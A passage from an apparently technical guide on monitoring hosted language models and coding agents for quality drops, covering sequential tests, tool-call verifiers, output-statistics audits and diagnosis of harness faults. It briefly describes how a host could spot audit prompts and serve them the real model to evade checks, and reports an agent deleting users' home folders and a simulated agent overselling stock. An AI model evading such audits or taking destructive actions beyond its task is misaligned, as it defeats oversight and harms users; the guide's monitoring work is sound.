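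Corrections of this kind don't help if the baseline is wrong. A baseline that is two points too high because of a lucky start makes every later month look two points worse. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown, who sells access to models from several providers, describes another daily series on SWE-Bench Pro. It sets a separate baseline for each model, the median score of its first 14 days, which was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Separate baselines are sensible, since a single one would have hidden an 11-point improvement or made the older model look faulty. But if each day has 50 runs, the median of 14 daily scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points by the simple formula, so a later drop of four points could easily come from error in the baseline.

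### Tests that run until the evidence is clear

Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated looks at the data. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It compares two possible pass rates, for example 58% (no change) and 50% (a drop), and keeps a running total of the evidence.

A pass is less likely if the rate has fallen, so it adds ln(0.50 ÷ 0.58), or −0.148, to the total. A failure adds ln(0.50 ÷ 0.42), or +0.174. The tester declares a drop if the total reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77, and no drop if it falls to ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56. Otherwise, the test continues. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% and the chance of missing a fall to 50% at about 20%.

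Here is an invented run with 50 tasks a day:

| Day | Passes | Failures | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 24 | +0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 28 | 22 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 23 | 27 | +1.29 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 21 | 29 | +1.94 | 3.24 |

The total passes 2.77 on the fourth day, so the tester declares a drop after 200 runs. If the tester updates the total after every run, the test needs about 150 runs on average when the true rate is 50% and about 100 when it is 58%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 240. These figures again assume that the 58% baseline is exact.

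The SPRT suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether yesterday's update made the product worse. It is less suitable for continuous monitoring, because a few good days can end the test before a fault begins. CUSUM (cumulative sum) solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so that good days before a fault cannot offset the bad days after it.

In the next example, a fault begins on day 4 and the alarm limit is 4:

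| Day | Passes out of 50 | Change | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 24 | +0.97 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 22 | +1.62 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 23 | +1.29 | 4.53 |

CUSUM raises the alarm on day 8, the fifth day of the fault. The SPRT would have stopped on day 2, with a total of −1.61, and classified the model as healthy.

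A limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once every ten months in this example, by a standard approximation. It detects a fall to 50% after about a week on average and a fall to 54% after about three weeks. A lower limit would detect both sooner but cause more false alarms. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* describes a public tracker that uses CUSUM to separate lasting declines from ordinary variation.

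When the tasks are fixed, both tests work better if they use each task's own pass rate instead of the average. If a fault lowers the log-odds of success equally on every task, a failure on a task the model normally passes 90% of the time is about five times as much evidence of the fault as a failure on one it normally passes 20% of the time.

### AgentAssay's claimed savings

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines sequential testing with several other ways to reduce the number of runs needed. Its verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. A fail requires evidence that the new pass rate is lower than the old one by more than a margin the tester has chosen. If there are too few runs to decide, the verdict is inconclusive. MarginLab could have described its January results this way.

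Bhardwaj tested the method on five models in three settings (online shopping, customer support and writing code) and reports that the SPRT reduced the number of runs by 78%. That is a larger saving than in the example above, and larger than the reduction of about 50% mentioned in the paper's introduction. One possible reason is that an SPRT stops very quickly when the true pass rate is far from the borderline. In the example above, a tester would need only about 30 runs to conclude that a model passing 70% of its tasks had not declined. Small declines are much closer to the borderline, so a tester looking for them should expect to save less.

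According to the paper, detecting a ten-point drop with 90% power also takes about 100 runs. That figure fits a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% when the baseline is known exactly. If the pass rate starts at 58% and the tester has to measure the baseline too, detecting a ten-point drop takes about 420 runs for the baseline and another 420 for the later pass rate.

Another technique summarises each trajectory as a short list of numbers, called a "fingerprint", that records features such as which tools the agent used and how it reasoned. A statistical test compares the old and new fingerprints. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, while comparing passes and failures never did. But a different fingerprint shows only that the agent's behaviour changed. If the agent completes as many tasks as before, a test of pass rates should show no change.

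The claimed saving of 100% applies to checks that reuse recorded trajectories and so need no new runs, such as checks of which tools the agent used and whether it followed set rules. Recordings made before an update cannot show whether the update made the model worse.

The experiments are also much cheaper than typical agentic benchmarks. All 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, while MarginLab's runs cost $2 to $3 each at API prices. Short, cheap tasks may vary less than long programming tasks, so the savings may not carry over to those.

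### Noise from the test machines

A score can also change because the machines that run the tasks have changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six settings for the limits on memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task's container as soon as it exceeded the resources in the task's specification, and the most generous had no limit. The model's pass rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

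Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mostly made runs more reliable. Infrastructure crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on their way to a solution. Beyond three times, the extra resources made the tasks easier. For example, in one task that required fitting a statistical model, some agents began by installing a large set of data science packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. An agent could also have written the mathematics itself, using far less memory.

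Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

A constant resource limit affects earlier and later scores equally, so it does little harm to monitoring. But moving to larger machines halfway through a series could raise the score by more than it fell in MarginLab's January alert and hide a real decline. Anthropic recommends setting two values for each task: the resources guaranteed to the container and a higher limit at which the system stops it. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the specification worked well.

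Leaving crashed episodes out of the score creates a different error. Suppose a model passes 60 of every 100 scheduled tasks, and all the crashed episodes would have failed anyway. If 5.8% of episodes crash and the tester leaves them out, the score is 63.7%. If the tester then repairs the machines and only 0.5% crash, the score falls to 60.3%, although the model has not changed. Tasks that never run cause a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

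Anthropic's engineers have also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured the effect. One of SWE-bench's creators, commenting on MarginLab's tracker, listed overloaded servers among the sources of noise. Others replied that a tracker should detect this effect, since users also have to work with overloaded servers. If the product gives worse answers when it is busy, those answers belong in the score. If it asks the user to try again later, most users will, so the tester should retry too and record the refusal separately. The tester should also spread the runs over the day in the same way every week, so that a change of schedule does not look like a change in the model.

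Another commenter suggested running a control, an open-weight model whose weights and settings the tester keeps fixed. If the tester runs it on their own hardware and in the same containers as the product, a fall in both scores suggests a problem with the test machines, while a fall in the product's score alone suggests a change by the provider. The control works best as a warning sign, because subtracting its change from the product's would add its noise to the result. Running the control as many times as the product would also roughly double the runs needed.

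Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the setups match. A tester who keeps the same machines for months can detect smaller changes, given enough runs.

### The tracker in March and April 2026

While users were complaining about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, one of them checked MarginLab's tracker for Opus 4.6 and saw the status "Nominal", meaning the tracker had detected no significant drop.

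The tracker had little chance of detecting any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed for the complaints. Its runs used fresh sessions, which could not trigger the deleted-reasoning bug. The instruction to write shorter replies was in place for only four days, or about 200 of the tracker's runs. If the instruction lowered the pass rate by three points, as it did on one of Anthropic's evaluations, the weekly average would have fallen by 1.7 points, less than the 4.8-point drop needed for an alert, and the chance of an alert would have been about one in eight.

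The lower reasoning effort lasted long enough to affect a full month of runs if the tracker used the default setting. Anthropic has not published the size of the loss. If it was two points, the tracker would have had about a 40% chance of flagging it at its monthly threshold of 2.3 points, even if the baseline from before the change were known exactly.

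## Cheaper checks to run alongside

A daily agentic test like MarginLab's is expensive and can reliably detect only a large drop in performance. Checks that use single replies, or even single tokens, cost much less and can reveal many changes sooner. Some replay stored conversations to see whether the model still calls tools at the right moments and in a valid format. Others compare the statistics of its output with those of an earlier sample. These checks don't measure how many tasks the model completes, so they can supplement agentic tests but not replace them.

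### Replaying stored tool calls

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. After users gave feedback about tool calls, Moonshot compared the hosts, found large differences, and published its test as the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test consists of 4,000 requests, each containing a conversation up to the point where the model has to reply and the tools it may use. The host's model replies once to each request, and a program compares the reply with the one from Moonshot's own service.

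Half of the requests are public, and *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of the documentation for the EvalScope benchmarking toolkit, shows one of them. In it, a user has been chatting about images on their phone, and the model can search the web or fetch a page. Moonshot's service replied without calling either tool, so a host's model that searches the web at that point has made an extra call.

Trigger similarity measures how far the two services call tools at the same moments. Here is an invented example with ten conversations:

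| Conversations | Moonshot's service | Host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Calls a tool | Calls a tool | Match |
| 1 | Calls a tool | Replies in text | Missed call |
| 2 | Replies in text | Calls a tool | Extra call |
| 3 | Replies in text | Replies in text | Not counted |

Of the host's six calls, four match, so its precision is 4/6 (67%). Of the five calls it should have made, it made four, so its recall is 4/5 (80%). Trigger similarity is the F1 score, which combines the two:

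F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 73%

Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that fit the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. If one of the six calls leaves out a required argument, schema accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Neither measure depends on whether a call is sensible, so a model would lose no points for searching for the wrong thing at the right moment.

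Even a perfect copy of the model would not reach a trigger similarity of 100%, because its replies vary from run to run. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the average was 84% for the model K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. It treats scores above 80% and 73% respectively as acceptable. These are some of the results for K2-0905 from November 2025:

| Service | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
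|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it made 18% fewer than Moonshot. Together's calls came at acceptable moments, but more than a quarter of them were invalid. A tester using only one of the measures would have missed one of these problems. A host can also call tools too often. On K2 Thinking, Chutes made 3,657 calls in the 4,000 conversations, compared with Moonshot's 1,958.

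Moonshot sells the service it uses as the reference, so it has a commercial interest in these comparisons. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an evaluation by Andon Labs as independent confirmation that Moonshot's API does better on tool calls. Anyone can also repeat much of the test, because half of the requests are public.

Testers can adapt the method to closed models and to measuring changes over time. They can cut saved trajectories at, say, 1,000 points, record what the model did next at each one, and replay the shortened trajectories to the same endpoint later. Trajectories cut just after an error message are especially useful, since they show whether the model still tries to repair a failed call.

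### How vLLM lost most of its tool calls

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on servers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used Moonshot's test to find out why K2-0905 rarely called tools when vLLM ran it. The weights were the ones Moonshot had published, so the faults had to lie in the software around them.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
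|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The most serious fault was a missing marker in the text that the model reads. A template turns the conversation into a single text and should end it with a marker that opens the model's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template explicitly names, and Kimi's did not name the one that adds this marker. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer discovered this by assembling the text separately and sending it through a simpler interface, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then named the setting in its template.

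Another fault appeared in conversations where an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template copied the list's code, including its brackets, into the conversation. Moonshot changed the template to handle both text and lists.

The last fault was in the code that reads the model's tool calls. Kimi labels its calls in the form "functions.search:0", but some stored conversations contained labels from other systems, such as "search:0". The model sometimes copied this format, and vLLM then discarded the whole call because it could not read the label. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before sending them to the model, and its engineers recommend that other hosts do the same.

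After the fixes, trigger similarity rose from at most 33% (implied by the original counts) to 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's service is compared with itself. Tracking schema accuracy alone would have made the repair look like a decline. Schema accuracy was higher before the fixes because the model hardly ever called a tool and so had few chances to get a call wrong.

In the remaining invalid calls that the engineer examined, the model called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. The compressed Gemma model in Jang and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the tools on offer. Moonshot AI describes schema accuracy as a measure of the engineering. It is a poor measure of the weights because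 a host with such a component could compress the model heavily and still score 100%.

### The wider verifier of 2026

In 2026, Moonshot released a larger set of tests alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how the model picks tokens. Others did not, and the company found that differences between its own API and other hosts were widespread. The new verifier has six parts:

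| Test | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Settings check | A host that doesn't enforce the required decoding settings |
| OCRBench | Broken image input, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in how the host prepares images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Faults that appear only in long replies |
| Replayed tool calls | Calls at the wrong moments or in an invalid format |
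| SWE-bench (software repair) | Faults that affect a complete agentic task |

The settings check costs almost nothing. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check sends a prompt to reply "OK" along with a setting that Kimi should not use, such as a disallowed temperature. A correct host rejects the request. If the host accepts it, users who choose that setting may get worse answers without knowing why.

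Moonshot AI includes the mathematics test because short replies can hide damage. It lets the model write up to 98,304 tokens per problem, which can reveal the effects of quantization and of bugs in the cache, where the server stores earlier computations while it writes a reply. Willison highlighted differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b on these same problems, with median scores ranging from 36.7% to 93.3%.

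The coding test makes the model deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, which a replayed conversation can't do because its history is fixed. Moonshot has not published the coding test because it needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code safely. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, and the company is looking for lighter agentic tests. Even for a model's developer, the full evaluation is better suited to runs before a release or after an alarm than to hourly checks.

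### Comparing log probabilities

The cheapest tests don't look at whether a reply is correct. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly even between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing groups and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They send the letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token each time, and average every token's log probability before and after a possible change. With three invented tokens, the comparison looks like this:

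| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| B | −2.60 | −2.40 | 0.20 |
| C | −4.00 | −4.30 | 0.30 |

The test statistic is the average difference, 0.17. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester pools the old and new replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the statistic for each split. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference of 0.17 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

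Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. With ten requests to each version, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment of the weights after a single training example. Hourly requests would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions would cost $332 a year and did almost as well. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.92 for log probabilities, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the margins of error overlapped.

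The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied for most likely, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The tester finds these prompts by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different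 first tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the APIs the researchers tested, and monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the model's text.

### Comparing the text of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare longer passages in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects about ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts, from both the deployed model and a reference. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date, so the test also works for closed models. A program counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If nothing has changed, an old reply should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one.

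With these 250 replies, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models in a median of 77% of trials. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1.

For an open-weight model, the tester can replace many of the API requests with local computation. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request one reply to each of 100 ordinary prompts and generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to that copy, then rank the API's reply among the local ones. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so about 10 of the 100 API replies should rank in the most unexpected tenth. If 30 do, the API is probably running something else.

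Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a quantized model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test detected 4-bit versions of three small models in 39% to 64% of trials. It detected 8-bit versions in only 5% to 13% of trials, compared with a false alarm rate set at 5%.

Honest hosts cause another difficulty, because they choose different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allowed for such differences and found that adapted versions of the two previous tests could no longer detect a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a similar model. Their own test works in three steps:

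1. Run the claimed model locally and score how surprising each of the 200 API replies is to it.
2. Find the one temperature that makes the whole batch look as ordinary as possible. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift all the replies together.
3. Count the replies that still look very unusual, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

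An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. When another model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 7% of simulated audits. The audit is worse at detecting close relatives of the claimed model. In one setting, the previous release of the same model answered a quarter of the requests, and the audit detected it at most 7% of the time. Hosts that used 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit of short replies.

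*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of statistics to tool calls. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and records which one it picks. With 50 replies to each of 20 such requests, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When a host added its own system prompt to an unchanged model, the test gave a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 53% for the rank-based test. But a model's preference among equivalent tools doesn't indicate how well it uses them.

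| Test | Requests per check | Smallest change it detected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | One step of fine-tuning | Log probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts | Up to about 1,500 to set up, far fewer later | Similar to log-probability tracking | Text, at the lowest temperature |
| Model equality testing | 250 | Quantization, in most trials | Text and a reference sample |
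| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 4-bit quantization, in some trials | Text and the model's weights |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Another model answering 10% of requests, in most settings | Text and the model's weights |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | Replacement by another model | Tool calls and a reference sample |

The figures come from different experiments, so they show roughly what each test can do, not which is best.

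### What the cheap checks miss

A change in output statistics doesn't show whether a model has become worse, become better, or changed harmlessly. For example, Zhu and colleagues applied model equality testing to a service hosting Mistral-7B. The test detected a difference in every trial, but the service had merely left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they restored the space, the test detected a difference in only 21% of trials. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 changes, one of which altered how a host displayed tokens but not the tokens' probabilities.

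A tester could keep such a test from flagging harmless changes by comparing only whether each reply is correct. Gao and colleagues note that their method allows this but becomes less sensitive, because a pass or fail contains much less information than the full text. The cheap tests are so sensitive partly because they detect differences that don't affect the user's work.

These checks also bypass the harness when the tester sends requests straight to the model, so they would have missed all three of the 2026 faults in Claude Code. A one-letter prompt can miss a fault that affects only long inputs, and a one-token reply can miss a change in answer length.

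These checks can miss rare faults too. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a tester who sent 24 requests a day would have had an 82% chance of never reaching the wrong servers on a given day. As with episodes, a provider would be much more likely to catch such a fault by checking each group of servers separately.

A dishonest provider could also recognize the test. Anyone can download 2,000 of Moonshot's conversations, so a host could send those to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. A lone "x" every hour and the published tasks of an agentic benchmark are just as easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such a trick could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Private conversations and ordinary-looking prompts, such as those Zhu and colleagues and Mei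 and colleagues use, are harder to recognize.

Agentic tests measure what the user cares about, but few people can afford to run them often enough. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran only a modest set of benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### A combined schedule

The company with the 50-task suite described earlier could combine the checks like this:

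| When | Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | One token from the API, using log probabilities or near-tied prompts | At most a few dollars a year |
| Every day | 28 or 29 of the week's 200 episodes in the real product | $86 a day |
| Every week | 1,000 private conversations replayed to the API | $35 a week |
| After an alarm | 600 episodes in the real product within three days | $1,800 each time |

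The episodes cost $3 each, as before. The replay cost is based on an assumed 10,000 tokens per conversation and GPT-4.1's prices. A model that reasons at length before each call would cost more.

The hourly check should raise an alarm only if the difference persists for a day, so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger a large run. It will probably raise few alarms, since Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, following up every one with a large run would cost the company about $1,500 a year for each endpoint it uses.

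Worse results on the daily episodes should also trigger a large run, even if the hourly check shows no change, because the daily episodes include the harness. A drop in trigger similarity or schema accuracy should trigger one too if it is clearly larger than the variation between several replays made when the model was healthy. The company should read these two metrics together with the number of calls, because schema accuracy was so misleading in vLLM's case.

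An hourly check also shows when a change happened. From the daily scores alone, the company would have to guess which episodes belonged to the baseline. With the date, it can compare the last 600 episodes from before the change with 600 new ones, which its regular runs collect in three weeks. This would reliably detect a fall from 50% to 42%. Knowing the date, the company could also use a sequential test and stop early if the evidence is clear.

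If the large run finds no drop, the change was harmless, beneficial or too small for 600 episodes to detect. The company should then save a new reference sample for the hourly check so that the same change does not set off the alarm again. It should keep the old baseline for the episodes, because several small declines in a row could each go unnoticed if the baseline were reset every time.

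## From an alarm to a cause and a decision

An alarm shows that a score has fallen. The tester still has to find out whether the product got worse and which part of it changed, then decide what to do. A wrong diagnosis can cost money, since a company might change providers over a fault in its own software.

### Confirming the drop

Some checks take minutes and don't require running a model. One is to see whether the provider's status page reports an outage, though the page's wording can mislead. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes requests that returned errors, not worse answers, and the company posted a fix six minutes after its first notice. Such an outage could explain episodes that crashed, but not episodes that ran to the end and failed.

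The tester should then replay the reference solutions and leave out any broken tasks. They should also list their own changes, since a company that connected three new tools last week may have caused the decline itself. Tibo reports that Codex users were connecting more and more outside tools to the agent, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

If the tasks are sound, the next step is to run them again. The new score should leave out the week that raised the alarm, because that week's result probably exaggerates the fall.

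### A worked case

Suppose the company with the 50-task suite sees its weekly score fall to 39%, while the hourly check of the API shows no change. The company runs 600 fresh episodes in the real product, 12 per task. It also uses its fixed harness to run the 34 tasks that suit it, again 12 times each, and compares the results with those from the last three monthly runs.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
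|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all 50 tasks | 312 of 600 (52.0%) | 258 of 600 (43.0%) | −9.0 points |
| Product, the 34 shared tasks | 220 of 408 (53.9%) | 176 of 408 (43.1%) | −10.8 points |
| Fixed harness, the same 34 tasks | 192 of 408 (47.1%) | 189 of 408 (46.3%) | −0.7 points |

The drop in the product's score is real, with a z of 3.1 across all 50 tasks. The middle row is needed because only 34 of those tasks also run in the fixed harness. If the whole drop had come from the other 16, the score in the fixed harness would have held steady whatever the cause.

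The table suggests that the product's harness caused the drop, but it doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. With 408 episodes each time, the fixed harness's true score could have fallen by up to 7.6 points. The evidence that the product's score fell further than the fixed harness's is also weaker than it looks, since the difference between the two drops has a z of only 2.0. The product may also use servers or API features that the fixed harness does not.

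To narrow the search, the company picks the ten tasks whose scores fell most and changes one thing at a time. It runs each setup 80 times over the same three days, in mixed order, so that busy servers affect all the setups equally.

| Setup | What differs from today's product | Passes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's product | Nothing | 33 (41%) |
| Last month's release | Harness version | 54 (68%) |
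| Reasoning effort set by hand to its old level | Reasoning setting | 35 (44%) |
| Same model through another cloud service | Provider | 31 (39%) |
| The company's own add-on tools removed | Customer's setup | 34 (43%) |

The first row provides a fresh comparison, which is essential because the company chose these tasks for their poor results, and scores would probably improve somewhat on a second run even if nothing changed. Last month's release scores 26 points higher than that row, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The other differences are all within the margin of error of about 15 points, so a second, smaller fault could still be present. The whole table costs $1,200 at $3 per episode.

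More general evidence also makes it reasonable to blame the harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Scores most often fell after changes to the code that manages context or communicates with the model. When they traced a decline to a specific change, that change had always passed the project's automated checks. Users who complained about such declines usually blamed the model.

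Fifty tasks are too few to measure small differences between releases, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. It does show why testers have to record the harness version with every run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, Claude Code was at version 2.1.116 on 20 April 2026 and had reached 2.1.277 by 18 September. The last part of the version number therefore rose by about one a day, although Anthropic skipped some numbers.

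At that pace, about 32 releases separate last month's harness from today's. The company can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Five rounds of 80 episodes each narrow the search to a single release and cost another $1,200. This works only if one release caused the drop and the provider still lets customers install old releases.

Providers can switch features on and off remotely, so an old version number doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. OpenAI's engineers removed more than 60 such switches while investigating Codex and planned to remove 80 more.

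### What only the provider can test

A provider can run the same tasks on each type of hardware and remove lines from the system prompt one by one. But with 40 lines and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one harmless line will appear to lower the score, so any suspicious line needs a second test on fresh episodes.

Lines in a prompt can also do harm together. Anthropic says its instruction to keep replies short hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". If either of two new lines is enough to cause the harm, removing just one of them won't improve the results, so the engineers would also have to start from the old prompt and add the new lines one by one.

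Companies that host an open-weight model themselves should check their own configuration first. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) lists 239 cases of wrong behaviour reported by users of open models, and the most common causes were faults in the environment or configuration.

### Reading trajectories for a cause

Once a drop has been traced to a release, a reviewer has to compare failed trajectories from that release with successful ones from the old release on the same tasks to find out how it happened. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) recommends splitting each trajectory into single tool calls or pieces of reasoning, which makes repeated failures easier to spot. The reviewer looks for the first difference that affected the result, since later errors often follow from it.

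In the invented case, the new release cuts off tool results after 200 lines. The agent acted on a cut-off result in 29 of the 47 failed episodes but in only 6 of the 33 successful ones. If cut-off results were equally common in both groups, they probably wouldn't be the cause. Still, harder tasks may produce both longer results and more failures. The company can settle the question by restoring the old limit and changing nothing else. If about 54 of 80 episodes then pass, the limit explains the drop.

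A model can help sort large numbers of failures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined cases where an older Gemini Flash model had correctly judged a document's relevance to a search and a newer one had not. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted the failures by cause, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand. Under one prompt, 31.3% of the failures came from giving too much weight to one aspect of the request. The pattern depended heavily on the prompt, which is evidence against a general loss of reasoning.

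The same symptom can have several causes. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code sessions also covered 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and found that they had become shallower. Either lower reasoning effort or a harness that deletes earlier reasoning could produce this, and both were present that spring. Investigators can use trajectories to decide what to test, but they still have to run the test to establish the cause.

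Careful investigation can reduce a handful of complaints to conditions precise enough for an engineer to build a test. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explained reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said it happened mostly when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox. To create a temporary folder, the model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

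### Turning a failure into a permanent test

Rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a failure exactly, because the model's replies vary and the data behind its tools may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and decision about what to do next, since a run could turn out differently at each of these points. Its cut-point replay method then reuses some of the recorded outputs and runs the remaining steps with new code.

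One of their examples is an agent that receives a request to sell about $1,000 of stock. It mistakes the dollar amount for a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay works like this:

1. It supplies the model's recorded request to sell 1,000 shares.
2. It runs the current version of the trading tool on that request, and then the agent's next step.
3. It checks whether the tool blocked the sale.

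The original tool fails this test, and a version with a limit on order size passes. If the replay took every output from the recording, it would return the bad sale each time and fail the corrected tool too.

Chawla and Koul tested the method on six recorded failures, and each time the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed. They then altered the repaired tools in 192 small ways, and the tests flagged 51 of the changes. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them had no effect on the recorded input and might matter on another. For instance, changing "more than" to "at least" in an order limit matters only for an order exactly at the limit.

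This is evidence that the mechanism works, but it does not show that the mechanism catches most faults. The agents had only three steps each, and their model responses were simulated. Chawla and Koul also wrote the failures, repairs and checks together.

The method mainly tests the software around a model. In the invented case, the company could replay a recorded 340-line tool result through each new release of that software and check that the last line still reaches the model. That test needs no model and gives the same answer every time. To find out whether the model itself has become worse at handling such a result, the company would have to run the live model from the recorded point, perhaps 20 times, and track how often it succeeds.

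### Looking at groups of tasks

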